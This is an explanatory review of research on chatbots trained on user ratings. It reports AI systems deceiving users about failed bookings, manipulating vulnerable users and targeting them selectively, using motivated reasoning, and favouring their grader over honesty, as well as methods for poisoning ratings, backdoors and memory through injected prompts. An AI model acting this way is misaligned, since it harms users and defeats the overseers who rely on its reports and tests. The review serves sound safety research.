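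In the booking-help task, the chatbot's booking tool always failed, and users couldn't see this. The chatbot learned to say that it had reserved the table or found the tickets. Sometimes it ignored the failure and asked for more details, or suggested that the trip might not be a good idea. Its instructions prohibited inventing ticket details, but also included a reminder that users would not know about an error unless the chatbot mentioned it, which made it easier for the chatbot to learn to lie.

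The simulated users who asked for advice were undecided about whether to do something risky. A third model estimated how likely each was to go ahead. Those who did then had a good experience, which raised their later ratings. The chatbot learned to leave out the bad consequences. It told a transplant patient that missing one dose of an anti-rejection drug probably wouldn't make much difference, and congratulated the patient afterwards. This setting comes closest to the incentive that Krueger and colleagues studied, because the chatbot gained by changing what users did. Ratings rose by only about one point, but the share of users who took the risk rose greatly, so a lot of harm can accompany a small gain in approval.

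The chatbot was already fairly agreeable on political questions before training. Afterward, it also agreed with extreme views, and it praised Stalin to a user who had asked whether political violence is sometimes necessary.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued. Some of it spread between settings. The chatbot trained only on therapy talk scored 9.6 with political users, as high as the chatbot trained on political conversations. The chatbot trained to advise on risky acts learned to lie about bookings, where it scored 7.7. But training on politics barely changed scores in therapy talk and slightly lowered them for bookings. A developer can't assume that harmful behaviour will stay in the kind of conversation that produced it, though it may.

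### When only one user in fifty rewards harm

Most people who tell a chatbot about an addiction presumably don't want it to encourage the addiction. Williams and colleagues therefore divided the therapy users into two groups. "Gameable" users rewarded the chatbot for supporting their harmful wishes, and the others rewarded it for advising against such wishes. The chatbot received notes about each user, like those a memory feature might keep. A gameable user's notes might record that the user believes the chatbot's advice is infallible, while another user's might record that the user is open to feedback.

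When only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot still learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful wishes, while behaving well with everyone else. In one example, a restaurant owner called Mateo had shouted at his staff and his wife and wanted to stop. The chatbot was tested with two versions of Mateo that differed only in his character traits. It praised the independent Mateo for facing the problem and offered to look for its causes. It told the gullible one that his staff and family were weak and that his wife should be more submissive.

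The ratings show how well this would hide in an average. Gameable users' ratings rose from 4.3 to 6.5, and other users' from 6.8 to 7.1. With 2% gameable users, the overall average rises from

$$0.02\times4.3+0.98\times6.8\approx6.7$$

to

$$0.02\times6.5+0.98\times7.1\approx7.1.$$

Gameable users account for only about 0.04 points of this increase. A company tracking average satisfaction would see a modest improvement, almost all of it from users the chatbot was treating properly.

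The notes about users are crucial because they help the chatbot tell gameable users from others. When Williams and colleagues trained a chatbot only on gameable users, its ratings rose by 4.3 points among those users but fell by 5.4 points, to 1.4, among others. If a chatbot had to treat everyone alike, that behaviour would raise its average rating only when more than about 55% of users were gameable. Once it can tell the groups apart, 2% is enough. In the talk *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, Carroll concluded that any information a model has about particular users lets it exploit their individual weaknesses.

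Removing the notes would not reliably prevent the chatbot from targeting gameable users. In follow-up experiments with equal numbers of gameable and other users, Williams and colleagues replaced the traits in the notes with an irrelevant preference. Gameable users liked red and the others liked blue. The chatbot learned to target the users who liked red even faster than it had learned to target gullible ones, perhaps because describing someone as gullible had made it more careful. With no notes and only subtle differences in the opening messages, it struggled to tell the groups apart after one message but did better after two. When the opening messages were identical, it had to rely on how users replied, and it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with others. Having less information made its targeting less accurate, so it also behaved harmfully toward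 some users who hadn't rewarded it for doing so.

The revised paper is more cautious than the original about the 2% result, saying that training *can* produce targeting, depending on how easy the users are to identify. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs*, a summary on the forum LessWrong, the researchers suggest that the number of gameable examples matters more than their share. A model can learn to talk about Paris even if less than 5% of its training data is about the city. If they are right, the risk is greater for large products than for small ones. OpenAI reported 500 million weekly users in April 2025, and 2% of them would be 10 million people. But the researchers chose the 2% figure, and the real share could be higher or lower.

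### Why standard tests miss it

Williams and colleagues gave the trained chatbots three publicly available tests. The first measures how much a user's hints change the chatbot's answers to quiz questions. The second measures whether the chatbot gives more positive feedback on a poem or argument when the user claims to like it or to have written it. The third measures how often at least one of 25 completions of a sentence is toxic. Lower scores are better on all three.

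| Chatbot | Sycophancy in answers | Sycophancy in feedback | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy talk, all users gameable | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy talk, 2% gameable | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Therapy talk, safety data mixed in | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Booking help | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Political questions | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| Advice on risky acts | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.10 |

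Two chatbots scored worse on the first and third tests. But the one that lied about bookings scored exactly the same as before, the one that encouraged risky acts looked safer than the original, and the one that targeted 2% of users scored slightly better than the original. The test questions contained no notes about a gullible user, so they couldn't trigger the harmful behaviour, and adding thousands of similar questions wouldn't have helped.

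Reading real conversations is better, but the sample has to be large enough. If 2% of users are gameable, a random sample of 50 conversations has about a 36% chance of including none of them. A company could instead run its safety tests with users' actual notes included. In the comments on the LessWrong summary, one of the researchers guessed that this would be cheap enough to do regularly and would catch some but probably not all of the harmful behaviour. Outsiders can't easily do this because they don't have the notes or the conversations the model learned from.

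### Two safeguards that disappointed

The first safeguard was to mix ordinary safety training into every round. Williams and colleagues used two public collections of rated answers, one from Anthropic, which made up 75% of the training data in some runs. This slightly reduced harm in some settings, but the therapy chatbot remained about as harmful as before. It also got the best scores of all on the tests for toxicity and for sycophancy in answers. A company relying on those tests would be more confident in a chatbot that was no safer with its users. The chatbot apparently learned from the safety examples how to answer questions like those in the tests, but its responses to people like Mateo were still shaped by users' ratings.

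The second safeguard used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, as a judge to remove conversations it judged harmful before training. The researchers tried a general question about harm, a long list of principles and a five-point scale with a strict cut-off. They also used the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. These filters often reduced harm, but none was clearly the best, and trying to combine their advantages didn't work.

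In booking help, the judge stopped the chatbot from learning to lie about bookings, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead. One user wanted a weekend pass to a film festival but had wondered whether reading so many subtitles would be tiring. After the booking tool failed, the chatbot agreed that it could be and suggested starting with a shorter film or a trailer. This is arguably worse than the lie, because the user would never learn that anything had gone wrong, whereas they would have discovered the lie on arriving at the festival without a ticket. Carroll compared the process to "whack a mole", because removing one behaviour leaves the incentive behind it in place.

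The judge failed in two ways. For bookings and risky acts, it missed subtle nudging, so many bad conversations stayed in the training data, even though its instructions for bookings explained that hiding an error counts as deception. A better judge might fix this. The second failure is harder to fix. In therapy talk and politics, the chatbot became harmful even though the judge removed most of the harmful conversations. The chatbot seems to have learned from differences among acceptable replies. If users consistently rate a slightly indulgent reply above a slightly stern one, training can make the chatbot far more indulgent than any reply in the data. A filter that checks each conversation separately can't detect that pattern.

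The judge rejected a large share of conversations in most settings, so a developer who tracked that share would have noticed a problem long before release. The problem would be much harder to notice this way if only 2% of users were gameable, because the share of rejected conversations might never rise much above 2%.

### Reasoning that justifies the reward

Williams and colleagues also asked a trained therapy chatbot to write out its reasoning before replying. During its training, 10% of the users had been gameable. The chatbot had never written out its reasoning in training, so the ratings had not directly shaped its written reasoning.

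Sometimes the chatbot wrote openly about exploiting a user's dependence. Much more often it argued that the harmful advice was good for the user, which the researchers call "motivated reasoning". They tested this with a user who had never taken methamphetamine and whose notes stated that thousands of doctors were certain it would kill him. The chatbot still recommended the drug in 19 of 20 attempts. In one attempt it reasoned that the doctors were wrong, and in another it misread the notes and concluded that he would die without the drug.

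Because most of this reasoning described good intentions, a company that searches the model's reasoning for bad ones could miss manipulation. The booking chatbot's reasoning also changed with training. The original model planned to apologise for the error. After training on users' ratings, it planned not to mention the error because mentioning it would not be helpful. In an example from the version trained with the judge, the reasoning didn't refer to the error.

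However, milder prompts produced vague answers, so the researchers used what they call a "very extreme" prompt, which told the chatbot to keep questioning its motives until it reached the root of them. A small model given such a prompt may invent motives, and written reasoning doesn't always reflect what produced the answer. The examples are better evidence that reasoning failed to prevent harmful advice than that the chatbot had the motives it described.

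### How far the simulation can be trusted

Williams and colleagues built much of the problem into the simulation. They told the rating model that gameable users tempted to overspend wanted the chatbot to approve. These users rewarded approval consistently, whereas a real person might welcome it one evening and resent it the next morning. The booking tool never worked, and risky choices reliably turned out to be fun. The chatbot's only reward came from the simulated users' ratings. Meta trained its chatbot to earn hearts alongside other rewards, and unsafe replies to adversarial prompts rose only slightly. But those prompts tested how the chatbot responded to people trying to provoke it, so they could have missed the targeting of gameable users that Williams and colleagues found.

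The researchers reply that they wanted to show that such behaviour can emerge, and that measuring how often it does would require real users. Repeatedly releasing a chatbot that might encourage addiction would be expensive and ethically doubtful. They also argue that their simulated users need to resemble only a small minority of real ones. In the therapy setting, that is a good answer to the objection that most people aren't like the simulated users. It doesn't answer the objection about consistency, because sparse and contradictory ratings should make targeting harder to learn, and the experiments don't show how much harder.

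In reply, they also cite a study by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, also from 2024, which used real people and found that RLHF can lead models to mislead human evaluators about factual questions and code. Williams and colleagues expect the problem to be worse with users, because a model usually knows nothing about the paid evaluator who will judge it but may know a great deal about a user. The argument is reasonable, but an evaluator being fooled by a wrong answer is quite different from a user rewarding a chatbot for supporting an addiction.

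Williams and colleagues found the same rise in harm in three versions of Google's Gemma 2, the largest with 27 billion weights. All three are small and old by the standards of late 2026. A more capable chatbot would probably be better at spotting vulnerable users, but a more capable judge would also be better at spotting subtle nudging, so it is hard to say which effect would be larger. The researchers expect stronger training methods to make manipulation more effective, but they could not test this because their attempts to train over conversations of up to ten turns were too unstable.

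Evidence from real ratings supports parts of the account. When Nie and colleagues trained models to predict thumbs-up from users of Meta's AI characters, the predictions depended too much on how satisfied the user had seemed earlier in the conversation and too little on the latest reply. Real approval signals can therefore reflect the user's state as well as the quality of the chatbot's replies. They avoided using these predictions as a direct reward, so their study can't show whether a chatbot would have learned to single out vulnerable people.

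Williams and colleagues also point to two real cases. In one, a chatbot encouraged a man who wanted to kill the Queen. In the other, a man died by suicide after talking with a chatbot. Both happened on platforms publicly known to train on some form of user feedback. The link is suggestive at best, because companion apps attract lonely and distressed people whether or not they train on user feedback, and few other companies had disclosed whether they did so.

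Simulated users may also become a normal part of training rather than just a stand-in for real ones. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) describes a growing body of work that finds promise in optimising language models with simulated users. A developer who trained this way would face the problem directly if the simulated users rewarded the wrong behaviour.

### Models that favour their grader

The chatbots in these experiments may have learned only that certain replies suit certain people. A model could also learn to predict what its grader rewards and use that prediction to shape its replies. Normal testing can't distinguish a model that does what its developers want from one that does whatever scores well, because the two behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developers want.

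In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) at Apollo Research and OpenAI tested whether a model's behavior depends on what it believes its grader rewards. They made two copies of a model and trained each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the automated grader rewards finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the other, the preferences are swapped. If the copy trained on the first set then favors finishing the task more than the other copy does, the difference must come from their beliefs about the grader.

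They applied this to saved versions of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, from a training run meant to improve capability, with no safety training. In one test, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest but could complete a coding task only by breaking that promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
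|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Even before reading any documents, the late version had broken its promise about 87% of the time. It could behave honestly, but did so mainly when it predicted that honesty would score well. Across 14 coding tests, later versions also followed the grader's preferences more on trivial matters, such as which quotation marks to use. When the documents instead described a conflict between what users and the company's leadership preferred, with no grader involved, the model's preferences changed comparatively little during training. In another experiment, Højmark and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model. A version trained to cheat on tests shifted its behaviour towards the grader's preferences by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the ordinary version.

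Other models provide related evidence. Højmark and colleagues report that early versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader would check and adjusted their work accordingly. They also cite 2025 research by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues, in which training on overt reward hacking increased misbehaviour on prompts unlike those used in training.

These results apply only partly to a chatbot that learns from its users. In the o3 tests, the grader and the user were different parties, and the model often favored the grader over the user. If the user is the grader, the remaining conflict is between what people approve of and what is good for them, which Højmark and colleagues didn't test. Their models also learned from automated graders, which score tasks such as coding far more consistently than people rate chatbot replies. The researchers suggest that a model might rely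 on rough habits about user satisfaction in ordinary chat, and reason about graders only in tasks that resemble its training.

Still, a company is likely to train the same model first on tasks with automated graders and later on users' ratings. A model that already adjusts to what it believes will score well might need fewer ratings to learn what a particular user rewards, especially if it can read notes about that person. Researchers could test this with Højmark and colleagues' method by training one copy of a chatbot on documents in which users reward comfort and another on documents in which they reward candour, then comparing the advice each copy gives to the same person.

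## Experiments with hostile users: teaching a chatbot falsehoods

A hostile user rates answers to change what the chatbot tells other people, whereas the simulated users who rewarded harmful advice wanted it for themselves. The hostile user might want the chatbot to spread a rumour about a company, recommend a product or write code with a security flaw.

The attacker here is an ordinary user, or a group of them, with no special access. They choose what to type and which answers to rate, but they can't write the chatbot's answers or access the company's training system. A rating can only reinforce an answer the chatbot has already given, and a chatbot rarely produces on its own the exact falsehood an attacker wants to spread. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025), a study from MIT, describes a way around this obstacle. It first appeared in July 2025, and the team later revised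 and retitled it.

According to the study, developers have had two other reasons to think ratings were fairly safe to learn from: many honest ratings should outweigh a few malicious ones, and earlier research suggested that preference training changes a model's tone and style more than its knowledge. The experiments cast doubt on both reasons, though less than a reader might conclude from some of the headline numbers.

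### Getting the chatbot to say it

The attacker writes a prompt that makes the model give a true answer some of the time and a false one the rest, then presses thumbs-up only for the false answer. Each rating follows the rules of the service, though the prompt would look strange to anyone who read it. If the company trains on these ratings, the model becomes more likely to give the false answer, and the attacker hopes it will also give that answer to people who ask about the subject in an ordinary way.

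A simplified calculation shows why the model needs to be undecided. Suppose it can give only two answers. Let $p$ be the probability of the false one and $s$ its log-odds, which is the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$. Training on an upvoted false answer raises $s$ in proportion to

$$\frac{d\log p}{ds}=1-p.$$

The average effect of each attempt is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gives the false answer. The effect is largest when $p$ is one half, where it is about 25 times as large as when $p$ is 1%. An upvote teaches the model almost nothing if it already gives the false answer almost every time. If the model almost never gives the false answer, an upvote would teach it a lot, but the attacker rarely gets the chance to give one.

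The attack selects prompts that the model could easily answer either way. Hillel and colleagues explain this slightly differently, saying that $r$, the log-ratio in the KTO formula, starts near zero for the selected prompts. But $r$ starts at zero for every response, so it can't distinguish these prompts from others.

The factor $p(1-p)$ also appeared in the theory of sycophancy, where it protects a model that rarely agrees with false claims. An attacker can remove much of that protection just by choosing the prompt. In tests of this step alone, OpenAI's GPT-5 gave the false answer 43% of the time, and a 7-billion-weight version of Qwen, an open model from Alibaba, gave it 47% of the time. Zephyr-7B, another small open model, included it in 68% of its responses. At 68%, the average effect is still 87% of the maximum.

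### What the attack changed

For the main experiments, the researchers trained Zephyr-7B with KTO. A typical training set combined 200 poisoned examples with 1,800 from a public collection of rated answers. The poisoned examples promoted insecure code, fake financial news or false claims about invented animals.

| What the attacker promoted | Poisoned examples | Type of test | Answers the attacker wanted |
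|---|---|---|---|
| Invented animal, basic attack | 200 of 2,000 | Choice of two answers | 51% |
| Invented animal, with a likely user question added to the prompt | 200 of 2,000 | Choice of two answers | 65% |
| Fake financial news | 200 of 2,000 | Choice of two answers | 80.7% |
| Fake financial news | 100, plus 10,000 clean | Choice of two answers | 73% |
| Insecure code | 200 of 2,000 | Choice of two answers | 53% |
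| Insecure code | 200 of 2,000 | Open task | 60% |
| Invented animals and fake news | Up to 2,000 of 5,000 | Open question | Little or no change |
| False facts, largest attack | 5,000 of 10,000 | Open question | 16% |
| Invented animal, DPO instead of KTO | 200 of 2,000 | Choice of two answers | 11% |
| Invented animal, DPO instead of KTO | 200 of 2,000 | Open question | 5% |

Without poisoned data, the model chose the false claim about an invented animal 5% of the time and the fake news 34% of the time. The attack greatly raised both rates but barely changed the model's score on a short general-knowledge test. A company that relied on such tests would have missed the problem, as it would have with the chatbots that learned to manipulate simulated users.

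However, a model that guesses at random between two answers picks the false one half the time. A score of 51% therefore suggests that the model had started guessing about whether the animal existed, not that it had learned the falsehood. The 53% for insecure code is also close to chance. The results for fake news are clearly above chance, though the model already accepted false claims fairly often on that subject.

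The 60% rate of insecure code is the most worrying result because the model wrote the code itself. The flaw disabled the check of a website's identity, which can let someone intercept the data a program sends. Code with this flaw still runs, so a programmer might keep it and even rate it well. But the results for open coding tasks don't include a rate from before the attack, so it's unclear how much of the 60% the attack caused.

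### Why open questions were harder

People usually ask a chatbot open questions, without offering two answers to choose from, and on these questions training mostly failed to teach the model the false facts. With training sets of up to 5,000 examples, as many as 40% of them poisoned, the model went back to answering as it had before training. When half of a 10,000-example set was poisoned, the model repeated the falsehood in 16% of its answers, but no ordinary attacker could supply half of a large company's ratings.

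Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is harder to overturn what a model knows than to strengthen a habit it already has. That would explain why insecure code, which models sometimes write anyway, spread more easily. In another experiment, though, they put the false answers directly into the training data as replies to plain questions, and 200 poisoned examples were enough for the model to give the false answer to 93% of open questions. The model could clearly learn the falsehood, but it seems to have had trouble applying what it learned from the attacker's contrived prompts to ordinary ones.

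Larger attacks may overcome this problem, as the researchers expect, but the only evidence is one preliminary result of 16%, which required adding thousands of poisoned examples.

The results for DPO were weaker still. The paper calls them "comparable" to those for KTO, which is hard to accept when KTO produced rates of 51% and 65% on the same kind of question. The effect is small whether the 11% reported for DPO is the final rate or the increase, which the paper leaves unclear.

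*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) also found that DPO limited an attack, even when the attacker could write the answers. It trained two models on preference pairs, 10% of which were poisoned to make the models express negative views of AI whenever the subject came up. This worked in 30% of cases for a model with 2.8 billion weights and 7% for one with 7 billion. This may be because a model can learn to prefer one answer over another and still be unlikely to write the preferred one. But companies can't assume that DPO will protect them, since neither study tested many versions of it.

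The findings of *LLM Hypnosis* may not apply to commercial chatbots. A script assembled the training data, so nobody carried out the whole attack by talking to a live chatbot and rating its replies. The trained models had about 7 billion weights, and the researchers couldn't test the safeguards that companies use. GPT-5 produced false answers when asked to, but the researchers did not train it on them. The study shows that ratings can change more than a chatbot's style, but it is much weaker evidence that one person could teach ChatGPT that an imaginary animal exists.

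### Does the number of bad examples matter more than their share?

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) suggests that receiving a large number of honest ratings may protect a company less than one would expect. The study examined backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when a prompt contains a particular trigger.

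The main experiment used 72 models trained from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. Larger models received proportionally more training text. Some of the documents were poisoned with a trigger followed by gibberish, to create a backdoor that made the model write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. At every model size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to create the backdoor, but 100 were not. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

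The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples. Souly and colleagues taught Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer harmful requests when they contained a trigger and to refuse them otherwise. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the researchers increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000. They found the same with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they trained through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service.

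This is likely because ordinary examples don't contain the trigger, so they give the model little reason to unlearn what the trigger means. Adding clean data can even strengthen a backdoor. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 600 examples in which a user named Michael asked for a bird and received a name that people no longer use. The model then answered Michael's unrelated questions in a 19th-century style 8% of the time. After the researchers added 20,000 examples in which other users received modern bird names, the rate rose to 72%. The contrast apparently taught the model to associate the old-fashioned style with Michael. The backdoor still required a minimum number of poisoned examples. In a test on another model, 100 poisoned examples produced a rate of only 8% despite plenty of clean data.

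Hillel and colleagues found some evidence that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their proportion for ratings too. The fake news reached 73% when 10,000 clean examples surrounded 100 poisoned ones. They suggest that clean ratings mostly concern other subjects and so don't push the model in the opposite direction. But if thousands of people ask about the subject under attack, such as the stock market, and approve of accurate answers, their ratings should counteract the attack. An obscure person or a small company would therefore be an easier target than a famous one. The experiment didn't test this, because its clean data was a general collection rather than ratings on the attacked subject.

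The finding also assumes that the poisoned examples reach the training data. Suppose an attacker supplies 250 of the 10 million ratings that a company collects, and the company trains on a random sample of 100,000. On average, the sample would include only two or three of the attacker's ratings. More honest ratings would then weaken the attack, because the sample size stays the same. A company that keeps every rating on rare subjects wouldn't have this protection for those subjects.

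It's also unclear whether the finding applies when a company trains a reward model on users' ratings. The bad ratings would first have to change the reward model, which would then have to change the chatbot. Other reward signals, such as one for accuracy, might counteract the change. Souly and colleagues cite Javier Rando and Florian Tramèr, who planted backdoors by poisoning a reward model's training data, but note that none of the earlier studies they reviewed measured how the attack's success varied with the mixture of clean and poisoned data.

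Their own attacker could also write the whole training example, which a hostile user cannot do. The experiments with ratings suggest that this matters a lot. An attacker who could write the answers needed only 200 examples to make false facts common in open answers, while 5,000 examples had a modest effect when the attacker could only rate them. In both cases, the number of poisoned examples may matter more than their share of the training data, but an attacker who controls only the ratings could need many more of them.

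### What a group can do

A company could limit how much any one person influences training, for example by using at most ten ratings from each account, but attackers can get around this by using more accounts. At that limit, 100 ratings would take ten accounts, and 5,000 would take 500. The attackers would need about twice as many conversations as ratings, since the chatbot gives the false answer only about half the time. One determined person could easily create ten accounts. Creating 500 takes more work, but companies that sell fake reviews manage far more.

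The attack on Tay showed how quickly hostile users can organise, although they didn't need to know anything about its training. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) found coordinated rating in ERC-8004, a system in which people use public blockchains to rate AI agents. Groups of accounts funded by the same sources mass-produced ratings and easily got around the rule against reviewing one's own agent. After the researchers removed the suspicious ratings, many agents had no valid ones left. The ratings affected agents' reputations rather than their training, but a company that used them for training would have trained mostly on manipulated ratings.

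Experiments with a music recommender suggest that coordinated changes can be hard to notice. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes a test in which people added one song to randomly chosen playlists in the training data. Changing a single playlist had little effect, but changing many made the system recommend the song more often. Recommendations for other users stayed largely the same, so a company checking overall quality would have seen little sign of the campaign.

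One defence is to give little weight to contributions that differ from what most people say. This works only if most people are honest. *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records* (2026) tested this defence on a medical model that several hospitals trained together, with an attacker controlling fake hospitals. Methods designed to resist outliers generally worked when the fakes were a minority. When half of the 20 participants were fake, all three methods tested failed.

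Even when a chatbot has hundreds of millions of users, attackers only need to be more than half of those who rate answers on the subject they are targeting. If only six people have asked about a particular local politician this month, seven fake accounts make a majority. Majority opinion is therefore a reasonable defence for common questions but a poor one for obscure questions, where the model also has the least existing knowledge to contradict the attackers.

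Companies can't just discard every group of similar ratings, because people sometimes coordinate for good reasons. If patients all pressed thumbs-down on dangerous advice about their disease, their ratings would look much like an organised attack. *Test-Time Collective Action* (2026) summarises a theory of how even a small group of users can steer a system that trains on their data, and mentions delivery drivers who together refused low-paying orders to raise pay. *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2026) extends the theory to several groups at once. The groups' success depends on their sizes and on how well their goals align, so rival campaigns could partly cancel each other out. However, that theory covers systems that sort data into categories, and nobody has tested whether it predicts what would happen to a chatbot.

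### Memory as a second target

An attack on a chatbot's memory can work by the next conversation, whereas an attack on ratings takes effect only after the company trains and releases a new version. *MemoryDojo* (2026) tests memory attacks, in which false information that an agent stores in one session can resurface in later ones. Tests before release won't find this information because it enters the memory afterwards.

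If a chatbot keeps a separate memory for each user, an attacker can't corrupt someone else's memory by talking to the chatbot. The attacker has to plant the instruction through the victim's own messages or a document the victim opens. Businesses are already trying this. Over 60 days, security researchers at Microsoft (2026) found 50 different prompts that told AI assistants to remember a company or website as a trusted source. The 31 companies behind them, one of which sold security products, often hid the prompts behind buttons labelled "Summarize with AI". When someone clicked, the assistant opened with the instruction already typed in.

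Microsoft counted attempts whether or not they worked. The prompts' success varied between assistants and over time, and some attacks previously reported against Microsoft's Copilot no longer worked. Prompts from health and financial sites are still a concern because a person who has forgotten clicking the button may take a biased recommendation as the assistant's independent opinion.

In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) tried to plant false memories about a user in AI assistants through material such as documents and web pages. The assistants stored them in up to 99.8% of cases with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 95% with Kimi-K2.6, an open model. When an assistant later retrieved a false memory, it took the action the attacker wanted in 60–89% of evaluations, depending on the model. The overall risk is lower than these percentages, because an assistant doesn't retrieve every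 memory in every conversation.

A hostile user can influence a chatbot's answers to others more directly when its users share a memory. *SMSR* (2026) reports that one user's interactions with such a system can affect its answers to all later users, and that an earlier attack planted entries in memory about 98% of the time. Keeping each user's memory strictly separate would block this route, so an attacker would have to find another.

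When users share a chatbot's memory, one person's harmless entries can cause problems for another, as Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe in *No Attacker Needed*. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026) tested agents that could see several users' preferences, each labelled by user. The agents were told to prioritize the current user, but they still sometimes followed someone else's preference, such as a taste for business-class flights or a rule for naming things in code. Labels and instructions that can't reliably prevent accidental mix-ups probably won't stop a deliberate attack.

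Attacks on memory do not always succeed, and some studies have tested them under conditions that made success too easy. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) criticises an earlier attack that depended on an agent storing the same text hundreds of times, which a system that removes duplicates would stop. *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* tested 20 models and found that they tended to correct planted facts that conflicted with their existing knowledge, but not planted preferences. False facts were similarly difficult to teach through ratings, and both results suggest that obscure subjects are most at risk.

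The strongest counter-evidence comes from *Membrane* (2026), a system that learns from experience which requests an agent should refuse. Its developers simulated an attacker who controlled the feedback and mislabelled requests. With poisoned entries added at a rate of 20%, the share of harmful requests that got through rose only from 2.1% to 2.5%. Wrongful refusals of harmless requests rose more, from 10.8% to 15.4%. The system rarely retrieved the poisoned entries, and a checking step removed at least a third of those it did retrieve. Membrane had learned from clean data before the attack began, so a system attacked from the start might do worse.

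This kind of protection makes a chatbot less useful. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that, in tests with simulated users, separating the memory by user or checking who owns each entry stopped the system from revealing one user's data to another. The same measures should keep one user's lies out of another's conversations, but they also prevent the chatbot from using what it learns from one person to help others. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) similarly found that letting agents save and retrieve information more freely helped them with long tasks but also gave attackers more opportunities.

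Feng, Qu and colleagues (2026) found in *Adaptation or Poisoning?* that updating the weights of four open models during a conversation raised their compliance with harmful requests by an average of 13 percentage points.

### Has anyone done this to a commercial chatbot?

None of these studies documents a case in which users corrupted a commercial chatbot's training through their ratings. Souly and colleagues say they didn't demonstrate a complete attack, because they didn't check whether their backdoors would survive the later training that a real product receives. Hillel and colleagues contacted major providers about their findings but attacked only models they had trained themselves. Tay is the most famous possible case, but nobody outside Microsoft can tell how much it learned from its attackers. Microsoft found real attempts in 2026, but they targeted chatbots' memory rather than their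 training.

Someone may still have tried. A chatbot that repeats a planted falsehood about a minor company looks just like one that has made an ordinary mistake. Outsiders can't see the ratings they would need to tell the two apart, and a company that discovered such an attack might prefer not to disclose it.

A company could test its own chatbot's resistance to attack by having staff invent a harmless fact, promote it through ordinary accounts, and check whether the next checkpoint repeats it in answer to plain questions. Because the fact would appear nowhere else, a chatbot that repeated it could only have learned it from those accounts. By varying the number of accounts and ratings, the company could also find out how large an attack its system can withstand, which no experiment on a 7-billion-weight model can establish.

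## Experiments on repeated updates: forgetting and slow drift

Continued training can make a chatbot worse even if nobody attacks it and every user rating is accurate. Suppose a company trains its chatbot on thousands of good coding conversations. The chatbot should get better at coding, but it may also get worse at German, or more willing to help someone write a threatening letter, because the coding data doesn't reinforce its other skills or its refusals.

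### Why new training damages old skills

A language model uses many of the same weights for different skills. When a developer trains it only on new data, the algorithm adjusts those weights to reduce errors on that data, even if the model gets worse at other tasks. Researchers call this loss of old skills catastrophic forgetting.

A simple approximation explains why the damage can be slow to appear. Suppose the original training reached the lowest possible loss on the old tasks, and a later update changes the weights by a small amount $\Delta$. The loss on the old tasks then rises by about

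$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta^{\top}H\,\Delta,$$

where $H$ is a matrix that describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. At a minimum this quantity is never negative, so the update can damage the old skills or leave them alone, but can't improve them. The damage grows with the square of the distance. Ten equal updates in the same direction do about 100 times as much damage as one, while ten in unrelated directions do about ten times as much on average. Real training stops short of the minimum, so new data sometimes improves old skills too.

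*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* includes a Wikipedia test with three updates, and after each one the researchers also checked facts that had not changed. One method trained the model while pulling it towards its previous version, which should have protected what it knew. Yet its score on the unchanged facts, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from about 0.30 after the first update to about 0.15 after the third. The pull was towards the latest version rather than the original, so it could not undo earlier losses. On a sequence of three unrelated tasks, however, the same method finished at or above its starting score on every task.

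Developers have two main remedies. One is replay, which mixes old examples into the new data so that training also has to keep errors on them low. The other is to penalise change, for example with a penalty for moving away from a reference model. Replay needs the old data, so a company that has promised not to train on users' deleted conversations can't replay them.

In *Position*, a paper on AI governance, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) say that current language models are largely static because of catastrophic forgetting. They also warn that a model that keeps learning could accidentally unlearn its safety training, which would make pre-release tests less informative.

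### Harmless data can weaken refusals

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) drew wide attention to this kind of unlearning in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat on Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers. They then gave the models 330 harmful requests and had GPT-4 rate how harmful each reply was. After one pass through the data, the share of replies with the most harmful rating rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2.

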